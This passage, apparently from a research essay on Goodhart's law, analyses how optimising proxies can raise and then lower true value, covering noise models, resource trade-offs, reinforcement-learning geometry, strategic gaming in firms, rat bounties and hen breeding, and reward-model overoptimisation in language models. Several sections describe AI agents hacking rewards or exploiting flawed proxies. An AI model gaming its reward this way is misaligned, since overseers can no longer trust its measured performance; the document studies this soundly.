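Reducing error does not always help, even when the error averages zero for every candidate. A footnote by Kwa and colleagues gives an example. Let true value be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If everyone's score has independent Gaussian error with variance 4, the expected true value at score s is s/5, which grows without limit. Now remove the error for every candidate whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and leave everyone else's unchanged.

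The improved test is much worse among the highest scores. A candidate with a true value of 10 is about ten standard deviations from the mean, while a mediocre candidate can score 10 with an error of about four and a half standard deviations. So nearly everyone who scores 10 is mediocre. Under the original test, lucky errors could also raise outstanding candidates to the highest scores, but the improved test removes those errors only for outstanding candidates.

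Kwa and colleagues give the limit of true value in this example as 0, the baseline, which appears to be a slip. The candidates with true value between −1 and 1 have independent Gaussian error, so the theorem for bounded true value applies to them and the limit is the top of their range, 1. Expected true value peaks at about 0.91 near a score of 1.7, falls to about 0.29 near a score of 4, and then rises toward 1, reaching only 0.56 at a score of 10. The broader lesson still holds, since the original test would give an expected true value of 2 at a score of 10 and more at higher scores.

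### How low the curve can go

When true value has no lower limit, dependent error can make selection arbitrarily harmful. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows how to build such cases from errors that average zero for every candidate. For example, let true value have the symmetric density ½e^(−|v|). Candidates with positive true value receive exact scores. A candidate worth −a receives an error of either +e^(a/2) or −e^(a/2), with equal probability.

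A good candidate can score above 100 only if it is worth more than 100, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. A bad candidate can do so if it is worth less than about −9.4 and has a positive error, which happens about once in 48,000 draws. The candidates who score above 100 are therefore worth about −10.4 on average. As the threshold rises, this average falls without limit.

The worst candidates in that example have enormous errors, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the curve can fall even when every candidate's error has the same modest variance. In their construction, the best candidates are worth 0 and there is no lower limit on how bad a candidate can be. Each candidate's error averages zero, but its tail follows a power law that becomes slightly heavier as the candidate gets worse. The exponent is 5 for a candidate worth 0 and 4.1 for one worth −9. As selection becomes stricter, the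 average true value of the selected candidates falls without bound.

The common variance in this construction can be made arbitrarily small, which brings the overall correlation between score and true value arbitrarily close to 1. So no correlation below 1 guarantees that hard selection is safe. The construction is deliberately extreme and requires a supply of worse candidates that never runs out, so real errors may never behave this way.

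Dependence is not harmful in every form. Majka and El-Mhamdi study true value and error that are jointly Gaussian but correlated. The calibration curve is then a straight line, as in the independent case, with slope

(Var(V) + Cov(V, e)) / (Var(V) + Var(e) + 2Cov(V, e))

The slope is negative only if the covariance between true value and error is below −Var(V), which requires the error to have a larger variance than the true value. For example, if the true value has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and expected true value falls with each candidate added after the first. Because the relationship is linear, this kind of correlation can make expected true value rise or fall as selection increases, but it can't make it rise and then fall.

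Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example combines dependence with heavy-tailed error. True value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the worst possible value is 0, and worse candidates tend to have larger errors. Across all candidates, the error follows a power law with exponent b and a smallest possible value of η. They show that the average true value of candidates who score above m shrinks toward 0 roughly as (η/m)^(b−1). With η = 1 and m = 10, this gives about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5.

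A larger b means a lighter tail, so a lighter tail does more damage here, whereas with independent error, heavier tails brought the curve down faster. The difference comes from how the power law arises. When b is at least 2, the error has a light tail at any single true value above 0. The overall tail is heavy only because candidates with true values near 0 have such large errors. A selector who knew the overall distribution of errors perfectly could not distinguish this case from independent power-law error, under which the average true value of the selected candidates would return to 1 instead of falling to 0.

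## The same curve without noise: limited resources and trade-offs

A curve can also rise and fall without random error, if the score leaves out something valuable and resources are limited. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. The count may be accurate, and at first a higher count may mean more good research. But time is limited, and eventually the department raises the count by publishing variations of the same paper.

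### A budget and some uncounted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of features, such as the amounts of various things people value. True value increases with every feature, while the proxy increases with some features and ignores the rest. Each feature has a minimum value. Every feature also uses up some of a limited resource, so the state can't have a lot of everything. An optimiser changes the state step by step until the proxy is as high as the resource limit allows. Selection strength here means how far this process has gone, and the natural baseline is the starting state.

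Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every uncounted feature is at its floor in that state. If an uncounted feature were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Spending those resources on a counted feature would raise the proxy, so the state would not have had the highest possible proxy. This holds no matter how much people value the uncounted feature.

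The theorem doesn't imply that the final state is bad. In another of Neth's examples, the features x and y must each be at least 0, and x + y can be at most 5. The true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximising the proxy drives x to 0, but it also gives the highest possible true value, 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate a harmful case with a platform that recommends content. True value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. In their run, true value rose, levelled off and then fell. With every other pair of features as the proxy, true value also eventually fell below its starting point.

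In a simple example, the platform starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and no feature can go below 0. The squares of these amounts add up to 100, so the platform can gain revenue or engagement only by giving up something else. If it shifts resources evenly, true value rises from 16 to 20, when all four features are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach 0.

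The turning point depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *sensitivity*, the true value gained per unit of resources spent on a feature. At the start, a unit spent on revenue adds seven times as much true value as a unit spent on diversity, so shifting resources toward revenue raises true value. The sensitivities are equal when all the features are at 5. After that, each further shift lowers true value, but the optimiser continues because the proxy still rises.

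The initial rise requires separate assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value rises near the starting state if the proxy counts the most sensitive features and the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it lowers uncounted features only when this is needed to raise counted ones. An inefficient optimiser could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and true value would then fall from the first step.

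### Neth's two-feature example

Neth uses a case with only two features, which could stand for happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can go below 0, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, which gives a true value of about 6.64. Maximising the proxy drives y to 0, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and true value are both about 4.25. True value therefore falls from 6 if the system starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 if it starts at (2, 2).

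Neth compares only the start and the end, without assuming any particular path between them. But neither starting state uses all the available resources, so an optimiser could first raise x without changing y, and start trading y for more x only when the resources run out. True value would then change as follows.

| Stage | Starting from (3, 3) | Starting from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 |
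| Unused resources spent on x | 6.58 | 6 |
| y driven to 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

On this path, both starting states give a rise-and-fall curve. The curve from (2, 2) ends slightly above its starting point but well below its peak. The decline is steep because each further increase in x lowers y by more. At (4, 2), a small increase in x lowers y by four times as much, and when y is close to 0, by nineteen times as much.

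The example also produces the curve under best-of-n selection. Suppose a selector draws feasible states uniformly at random and keeps the one with the highest x. Numerical integration gives an expected true value of about 3.8 with one draw, 5.0 with fifteen and 4.5 with a thousand. The expected value approaches 4.25 as the number of draws grows. The selector measures x exactly, but x still differs from true value by y. This error depends on true value, so the result for independent log-concave error doesn't apply.

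### When the end is worse than the start

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, under which optimising any incomplete proxy can become arbitrarily harmful. Compactness requires that, for every true value, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have at least that value form a closed and bounded set when the floors are ignored. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either breaks the resource limit or has a lower true value than the one given. By the theorem, Compactness holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy pushes true value below any chosen level, provided that the floor of an uncounted feature is low enough.

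Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to explain the fall, because the harm depends on the floors. The two-feature example satisfies Compactness, yet the optimiser that starts from (2, 2) ends with a higher true value, since y can't go below 0. If the floor for y were −10, the final true value would be about −5.7 from either start, and x would have gained less than 0.1 from the loss of ten more units of y. A reviewer made a similar point in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), interpreting the theorem to mean roughly that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad.

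Neth also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every measure of true value that has a lower limit. Suppose an S-shaped function maps x + y into the range from 0 to 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, so the optimiser that starts from (3, 3) still ends in a worse state. But every feasible state now has a true value of at least 0, and without floors the set of feasible states is unbounded, so Compactness fails.

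He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest possible true value, some uncounted feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some uncounted feature is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start.

Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best state. It holds in the two-feature example from either start. Actual Balance implies that the optimiser ends with lower true value than it started with. It holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). Both conditions require only a ranking of states by true value, not an exact scale.

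Given the theorem about floors, assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion. The condition is still useful because it replaces a question about optimisation with one that people can sometimes answer, namely whether losing a feature altogether would be worse than the present situation, whatever they gained in return. Neth notes that the condition also allows true value to fall from the first step, and that his results apply only to the long run.

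An agent that optimizes a proxy can fall short of the optimum without the true value it produces ever declining. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI agent that divides a finite budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. They prove that the agent doesn't use its budget as well as it could. But in their model a larger budget never reduces effort on any dimension, so a more capable agent produces more true value even though the evaluation is incomplete.

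### The geometric account in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the shape of the set of possible behaviours to explain the rise and fall of true reward. They describe each policy, or rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a convex solid with flat faces. Total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function has a direction in which reward rises fastest.

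An optimiser that starts inside the solid first moves in the direction of the proxy reward. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and true reward may then fall.

Suppose an optimiser moves across a flat map on which the proxy increases fastest 10 degrees north of east, and a wall running north to south blocks any further movement east. The optimiser reaches the wall and slides north, because that still raises the proxy a little. If the true reward increases fastest 20 degrees south of east, it rises on the way to the wall and falls as the optimiser slides north. If it increases fastest 5 degrees north of east, it rises all the way. The resource limit in Neth's example works like the wall, except that it is curved.

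Karwowski and colleagues also show that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. Later faces therefore tend to turn the optimiser further from the proxy's direction, so true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

They tested how often this happens in small artificial environments, including grids, grids with a cliff edge, random networks of states, and trees. In each run, they blended the true reward with a second random reward to make ten proxies of varying accuracy. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks. Still, the fall was common without noise in the proxy, though most of these imperfect proxies did not produce it.

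A proxy can point in nearly the same direction as the true reward and still lead to the worst possible result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable goal only by passing through an unpleasant intermediate state, and must then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the goal is worth 20, the intermediate state −1 and the wait 0, and that the wait averages 100 steps. Repeating the cycle earns about 0.2 per step. If the proxy values the intermediate state at +1 and is otherwise exact, its direction differs from that of the true reward by only about 5 degrees. But the agent now earns more proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state forever, which gives a true reward of −1 per step.

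### Stopping early and limiting the optimiser

If the decline comes only with further optimisation, a designer can try to stop in time. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The designer stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, the designer stops when the rate falls below half its maximum. On the map, the rate drops to about 17% of its maximum at the wall, so the rule stops the optimiser there.

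The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops early because it has to prevent a decline for every possible true reward within the angle. On the map, it would also stop an optimiser whose true reward would have kept rising.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general result, called Goldilocks' Law. The baseline is the best average performance an agent can achieve without any information about its environment or the designer's wishes. The law concerns an agent that is penalised for moving away from the policies that achieve this baseline. However few bits of information the designer can communicate, there is a proxy within that limit that lets the agent beat the baseline at some positive level of optimisation pressure. The result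 requires some chance that one of the baseline policies is actually better than another.

In the same paper, they show that a fully capable agent needs a proxy with an enormous amount of information to avoid catastrophe, assuming among other things that the values of different outcomes are independent. Together, the two results describe an agent that improves on the baseline under light pressure and falls below it under full pressure. The fall below the baseline assumes that uninformed behaviour leaves the world in a much better state than the typical outcome a capable agent could bring about. Actual Balance similarly requires a starting point worth preserving. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but it gives no method for finding them and does not guarantee that any particular flawed proxy will work.

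### What the shape leaves open

The best-of-n curve depends only on the expected true value at each rank of the proxy, so it doesn't show whether the top candidates scored well by luck or at the expense of something the score ignores. Independent noise can't produce a curve that goes below the baseline, but a curve that peaks and then declines while staying above the baseline could come from heavy-tailed noise or from an exact score under a resource limit. Selection on noise is therefore at most one of several formal causes of rise-and-fall curves, contrary to premise 6 of the argument for universality.

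Telling the two sources apart requires evidence beyond the curve, such as a second measurement of the winner. If independent noise produced the top score, the winner will usually score lower on a fresh test. In Neth's example, a second reading of x would be identical, and only measuring y would reveal the loss.

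## Deliberate manipulation and passive selection

Heavy-tailed noise and limited resources can each make the curve fall even if nobody reacts to being measured. In the case Goodhart described, people did react. A firm can optimize a proxy harder by taking the top scorer from a larger pool or by paying more for each point, but paying more also gives the people it measures a new reason to change their behavior.

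### Fixed, bred and responsive pools

Let P(v, s) be the share of candidates in the pool who have true value v and score s. A selection rule gives each candidate a weight w(s) that depends only on the score. Selection is *passive* if P stays the same whatever rule the selector adopts. The selected group then has the distribution

w(s) · P(v, s) / (sum of w(s) · P(v, s) over the whole pool)

The selection rule changes how many candidates get through at each score, but not the mix of true values among candidates with the same score. The calibration curve is therefore the same under weak and strong selection, and any decline is already latent in the pool before selection.

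*Strategic manipulation* changes P itself, because those being measured know or guess the rule and act on it. Announcing the rule can be enough to cause this. For example, applicants may start memorising past papers as soon as a firm says its test will count, before it has hired anyone.

Breeding animals and training a program fall between the two. The selector keeps the high scorers, produces variations on them and selects again. Each round's pool depends on the earlier winners, so it can come to contain candidates that nobody would ever have drawn from the first pool. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection as a case of this kind. It requires no intent, as John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, emphasise. (A pool can also change for reasons unrelated to the rule, as when simulated firms draw new luck every year.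 Selection from it is still passive.)

Search and manipulation differ in how the rule affects the candidates, though many people do both. In search, the rule affects them only through its results, so a secret rule works as well as a public one. In manipulation, the candidates use information about the rule before it has acted on them. A salesman who tries things at random and repeats whatever earned a bonus is searching, while one who reads the bonus scheme and looks for gaps in it is manipulating.

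### The Hanoi rat bounty

In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Franceschini interviewed the historian Michael Vann about a campaign against plague in French colonial Hanoi. Vann had found about a hundred daily forms in the archives, dated April to July 1902, that listed the number of rats killed. The count began at a few hundred a day and soon reached the thousands. It was often between 7,000 and 14,000, and peaked at over 20,000. The city was paying a few cents for each tail. After three months, officials discovered that residents were farming rats, cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed. Smugglers were also bringing rats into the city from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region.

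This was manipulation by the definition above, because the farmed rats existed, and the smuggled rats were in Hanoi, only because of the bounty. Manheim and Garrabrant call this pattern a "cobra effect", in which an incentive leads people to change some cause of the measure that had been constant or unnoticed. Before the bounty, the number of tails depended on how many rats people caught in the city, and rat farming played no part.

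The case is better evidence of a mechanism than of a rise-and-fall curve. The forms record the proxy, tails or kills, rather than the number of living rats. The archive also doesn't show what would have happened under a smaller bounty. John and colleagues write that the rat population surged when the programme ended and people released their worthless stock. If so, the city may have ended up worse off than with no bounty, but that compares only two points, which isn't enough to show a curve.

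### Teaching to the test

"Teaching to the test" covers several processes. In two of them, the teacher is responding to the rule. A teacher may drop essay writing to make time for the arithmetic on the exam, which improves one skill at the expense of another. Or a teacher may cheat. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 after giving her geography classes the answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

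But a school could end up with the same narrow lessons even if no teacher changed how they taught. Suppose some teachers have always taught narrowly, and the head renews the contracts of those whose pupils score highest. Narrow teachers will then make up a growing share of the staff through passive selection. If new teachers also copy the lessons of high-scoring colleagues without knowing why those lessons work, the school is searching for lessons that raise scores. An inspector who sees only the lessons can't tell these cases apart. Knowing how the same teachers taught before the scores counted would help.

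### Hens bred for egg counts

The biologist David Sloan Wilson tells a well-known story in the introduction to Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with the poultry geneticist William Muir. In Wilson's version, Muir kept nine hens to a cage and bred from the most productive hen in each. Several generations later, a cage held three plucked survivors that had killed the other six. The best layers had been bullies that kept their cage mates from laying. If this were accurate, it would be a clear example of search without intent, because bullying would raise a hen's own egg count and breeding from the top layers would multiply the bullies.

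The original study had a different design. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed each sire family in its own cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole. He compared this line with an unselected control line in one-bird cages. Annual mortality in the group-selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and annual eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Neither line was bred from the best hen in each cage. A review, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, describes the design the same way. Wilson's version has nevertheless spread. Aarssen (2008), in *Group-Selection for ‘Goodness’?*, repeats Wilson's description of the experiment while disputing his conclusion that the group-selected hens had become cooperative.

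The aggressive hens were real, but they came from a commercial strain. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) explain in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* that Muir sampled the strain again 20 years after his first sample, during which time its breeders had selected for productivity in single-bird cages. Muir says in the interview that they used single-bird cages because nobody can tell which hen laid an egg when several share a cage. He then put the different lines in 12-bird cages without trimming their beaks. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the new commercial hens had died, compared with 54% of the unselected control line and 20% of the group-selected line. The commercial hens laid the most eggs when housed alone, but the group-selected hens laid the most in shared cages.

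The breeders selected hens in single-bird cages, where a hen can't raise her egg count by bullying, so they weren't rewarding bullying itself. Aggression may have come along with genes for high output, or it may have spread because it carried no penalty there. The failure is closer to Garrabrant's extremal variant, because the lines' ranking in single-bird cages did not hold in shared ones. The comparison is between whole commercial lines, so other changes over those 20 years may also have contributed. Farms also usually trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking, but Muir did neither.

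Quail provide a better-controlled case. *Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs* (Muir, 2005) set out a method for separating the effect of an animal's genes on its own growth from their effect on its neighbours' growth. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises an experiment in which two lines of quail were bred for weight at six weeks, with limited access to food. Over 23 cycles, the line selected on both effects gained about 0.5 grams per hatch. The line selected only for the effect on a bird's own weight did not gain weight, and its deaths rose by about 0.3 per hatch because the birds' effect on their neighbours had worsened.

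*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes a later experiment in which only the housing differed. The same selection procedure was applied to birds kept in groups of 16, either with half-siblings or with birds from other families. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per cycle in the family groups and by 0.13 grams in the mixed groups. In a family group, a bird that harms its neighbours also lowers the estimated merit of its relatives.

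The quail experiments show that breeding on an incomplete score can cause harm that neither the birds nor the breeders intended. The badly selected line stayed at about the same weight throughout, so the experiments don't show a rise-and-fall curve.

### A gaming model without noise

Manipulation can produce the full curve without noise or selection. Suppose identical employees each choose real effort e and gaming effort g, at a cost of (e + g)²/2. The score is e + 2g, so gaming earns twice as many points per unit of effort as real work. Learning to game costs a further 6. The firm pays b per point, and true value is e.

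An employee who only works sets e = b. This earns b² in pay and costs b²/2, which leaves b²/2. An employee who has learned to game has no reason to do any real work, because gaming always earns more points for the same effort. The best choice is then g = 2b, which gives a score of 4b, pay of 4b² and an effort cost of 2b². After the cost of learning, this leaves 2b² − 6. Gaming is therefore worth it when

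2b² − 6 > b²/2, that is, when b > 2

As pay rises from 0 to 2 per point, true value rises from 0 to 2. Just above 2, everyone switches to gaming and true value drops to zero. The average score jumps from 2 to 8, which makes the scheme look more successful than ever, and the wage bill per employee jumps from 4 to 16.

The curve rises at first because learning to game has a cost. If that cost were zero, employees would game at any positive rate of pay, and true value would stay at zero. Employees switch to gaming when the pay per point, b, reaches √(2F/3), where F is the cost of learning. A firm that quadruples F, perhaps through audits, can therefore pay twice as much per point before its employees switch.

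In practice, some people find gaming easier than others, or have fewer scruples about it. Suppose the cost of learning to game is spread evenly across employees from 0 to 12, so the average is still 6. The share who game is then b²/8 and average true value is b − b³/8, until b reaches 2.83 and everyone games.

| Pay per point | True value if everyone's cost is 6 | Share who game if costs vary | Average true value if costs vary | Average score if costs vary |
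|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 13% | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| 1.63 | 1.63 | 33% | 1.09 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 78% | 0.55 | 8.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 12.00 |

The cliff has become a smooth hump with a lower and earlier peak. Each employee's curve still rises in a straight line and then drops to zero, but the drops come at different rates of pay. Someone who saw only the averages could easily mistake the result for the effect of a noisy score. They could tell the difference from the individual scores, which fall into two groups, with the workers at b and the gamers at 4b.

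If a fifth of employees would never game, however high their pay, the average would eventually rise again. Once everyone else was gaming, higher pay would still make the honest fifth work harder.

In this model, employees can game the metric at any rate of pay, but they do so only above a certain rate. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for systems in which several parties train a shared machine-learning model. It defines a manipulability index, which compares how much a participant's change can raise the metric to how much it raises welfare. A high index means the metric can move independently of welfare, but it doesn't guarantee harmful gaming.

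### Effort diverted to measured tasks

An incentive can backfire even when employees don't cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom study jobs with several tasks, some of which are hard to measure, and mostly assume that the burden on the employee depends only on the total attention the tasks take. Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided. The school can ask for a sensible mix of basic skills and creative thinking. If it then pays a small bonus for basic skills, the teacher earns less for an hour of creative thinking than for an hour of basic skills, and so moves all the creative thinking hours to basic skills. When both kinds of teaching matter enough, true value falls as soon as the school introduces the bonus.

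Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good objective measure of part of the job and the employee responds strongly to pay. More generally, they show that the case for rewarding one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure.

With less extreme assumptions, the curve rises before it falls. Suppose a teacher gives t₁ units of attention to tested skills and t₂ to untested ones, and that true value is t₁ × t₂ because pupils need both. The teacher gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of attention, earns a bonus b for each unit of t₁, and bears a cost of (t₁² + t₂² + t₁t₂)/2. With no bonus, the teacher gives 2/3 of a unit to each, and true value is about 0.44. A bonus of 0.25 raises t₁ to 1 and lowers t₂ to 0.5, so true value rises to 0.5. With a bonus of 1, t₂ and true value are both zero. Any bonus above 0.5 leaves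 the pupils worse off than no bonus.

The trade-off is the same as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with attention as the limited resource. But here the teacher makes the trade-off, and only because of what the school pays for. An employer can therefore also respond by changing the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, as well as restricting activities that compete for the worker's attention.

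In support, they cite findings that electronics firms tend to use their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when some aspects of the representatives' performance are hard to measure. They also point out that franchise owners face strong incentives while managers of identical company-owned stores receive no incentive pay. These patterns fit the theory, but they only show which incentives firms choose, not whether true value falls under stronger ones.

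### Scores that lose information as the stakes rise

Manipulation sometimes leaves true value unchanged and only makes the score less informative. For example, *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) notes that consumers can improve their credit scores by spreading the same spending over several credit cards. This lowers the share of available credit they use but does not make them any less likely to default.

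Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this with two traits. Each person has a natural action η, the score they would get if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability γ. The decision maker wants to know η and puts a weight β on the score. The person's actual score is

x = η + mβγ

where m measures the stakes, or how easy the score is to manipulate. The error is mβγ, so doubling either the stakes or the weight doubles everyone's error.

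If everyone had the same gaming ability, all scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. Differences in gaming ability do the damage, because a high score may then belong to a good candidate or to a good gamer. Suppose η and γ are independent and both have variance 1. The correlation between score and true value is then 1/√(1 + m²β²), which is 1 when nothing depends on the score, 0.71 when mβ is 1, and 0.45 when mβ is 2. In a related paper, *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) find that higher stakes make behavior more informative about people's gaming ability and less informative about their natural actions.

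A decision maker who overlooks this has to keep correcting the formula. With m = 1, the weight estimated from scores collected before they mattered is 1. Once that weight is in use, people game the score, and the estimate from new data falls to 0.5. At 0.5 they game it less, and the estimate rises to 0.8. The corrections settle at about 0.68, where the weight in use equals the weight estimated from the resulting data.

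Frankel and Kartik prove that the weight on the score is still too high at this resting point. In the same example, the best weight is about 0.59. The average squared mistake is 1 if the decision maker ignores the score, about 0.32 at the resting point and 0.29 at the best weight. At a weight of 1, the average squared mistake returns to 1, so relying fully on the score is no better than ignoring it. Accuracy rises and then falls as the weight increases, even though nobody's true value has changed. Competition may keep decision makers from using the best weight, because a single bank that gives credit scores less weight than the current data justify would be at a disadvantage.

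Frankel and Kartik show that this conclusion can reverse if the decision maker values gaming ability enough in its own right. For example, a student who is good at preparing for tests may also be good at preparing for university courses. Their paper also points out that manipulation doesn't always destroy information. In the classic signalling models of economics, better candidates find it easier to raise their scores, and the decision maker can still tell from the scores exactly who is better.

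### Manipulation described as error

The error in a score includes any manipulation. In the gaming model, the error is zero for workers and 4b for gamers. This description works well if the stakes and the rule stay fixed, because a selector can then estimate the calibration curve from people who already face those stakes, and the earlier results about tails and dependence apply.

If η and γ are independent Gaussians, for instance, the error at any fixed level of the stakes is Gaussian noise. The average quality of the top scorer then always increases with the number of candidates, provided that a larger pool doesn't change how people behave, but it falls as the stakes rise.

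Calling manipulation "error" hides this difference, because it implies that the error is a fixed property of the test. It also implies the wrong remedy, which is to give a score the weight that past data support. That weight is best when the noise is ordinary. But in Frankel and Kartik's example, data collected under the best weight of 0.59 would support a weight of 0.74. A decision maker who adopted 0.74 would cause more gaming and make worse decisions.

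The description also leaves out changes in true value. In the gaming model, the gamers used to be productive workers, so the firm loses their work as well as the accuracy of its scores. It can't recover that work by choosing more carefully among them. The firm pays everyone by the same formula, so the model involves no selection, and regression toward the mean can't explain why its curve falls.

### Tests that separate the accounts

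Suppose a firm has relied increasingly on a hiring test and its hires have become worse. The table shows the expected results of four diagnostic checks if the decline came from independent noise in a fixed pool, search without intent, or strategic manipulation.

| Test | Independent noise | Search without intent | Strategic manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the pool and select harder within it | True value still falls | The fall disappears if the pool predates the search | The fall disappears if the pool predates the rule |
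| Keep the measure secret | No change | No change | The fall shrinks or disappears |
| Measure the winners again, independently | Scores drop on a repeat of the same test | Scores stay high on the same test, but a different measure shows the loss | Scores stay high if the same trick works, but drop on a measure it can't affect |
| Raise the stakes but choose the same number | No change | No change | Scores rise and the winners' true value may fall |

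To freeze the pool, a firm could give the test to employees who have nothing to gain from it and record how well they do their jobs over the next few years. It could then calculate how well the top scorer among 2, 10 or 50 of them did. If the top scorer's true value falls as the group gets larger, the people being measured can't have caused the fall by responding to the rule. Finding no fall is weaker evidence, because a fall might still begin in a larger pool.

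Selection rules are hard to keep secret because people can often infer them from who gets rewarded. Some measures are also public by design. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* cites a U.S. News ranking with published weights of 40% for perceived quality, 25% for selectivity, 20% for placement success and 15% for faculty resources, so schools that want to climb the ranking know what to work on. Secrecy can also reduce real effort, since people who don't know what counts can't work toward it. A firm could instead create several equally relevant tests and choose one at random after the applicants have finished preparing.

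A second measurement exposes an error only if it doesn't share that error. Repeating the same test removes luck, but someone who has memorised the question bank will do well both times. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which would raise scores even on two different exams. A better check on manipulation is to repeat the test with nothing at stake. In Frankel and Kartik's model, people would then go back to their natural actions, while ordinary noise would be as large as before. Neither kind of repeat would reveal a flaw like the commercial hens' aggression, which shows up only in a shared cage. The hens would lay just as well in a second single-bird cage.

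Raising the stakes is the most direct test because it changes behaviour without making selection stricter. Suppose a university always admits the top tenth of applicants by score, and η and γ are independent with variance 1. As mβ rises from 0 to 1 and then to 2, the average true value of those admitted falls from 1.75 standard deviations above the mean to 1.24 and then to 0.78. If selection were passive, all three averages would be the same.

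The curve can fall below the baseline if the worst candidates are also the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik consider this plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on quality. With a correlation of −0.6 between η and γ, the top tenth would be about 0.2 standard deviations worse than average when mβ is 2.

In a real experiment, a larger prize may also attract different applicants or encourage more real effort, so the university would have to keep the same group of applicants and measure how their true value changed. It should also try lowering the stakes again. If selection is passive, the old results should return as soon as the old stakes do. In the gaming model they would not, because employees who had already learned to game would continue at any positive rate of pay. Similarly, a breeder who relaxed the selection rule would still have the aggressive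 hens.

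## Measured curves in language models

In most of the experiments below, a reward model scores n answers from a language model and selects the highest-scoring one. The language model is frozen, meaning it isn't trained during selection, so its answers all come from the same distribution whatever scores they get. This is about as close to passive selection as a real system gets. Researchers can also draw and check thousands of answers, which employers can't do with job applicants.

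A candidate's score on a hiring test depends partly on luck on the day, but a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. Its errors count as independent noise only if, across the possible answers to a question, they are unrelated to how good the answers are. When answers are either right or wrong, the errors must have the same distribution for right answers as for wrong ones.

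### The gold-judge experiments of 2022

Researchers had often seen the rise-and-fall curve by 2022, but measuring it carefully would have required a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then select answers by a proxy's score and check the gold scores of those answers without collecting human judgements.

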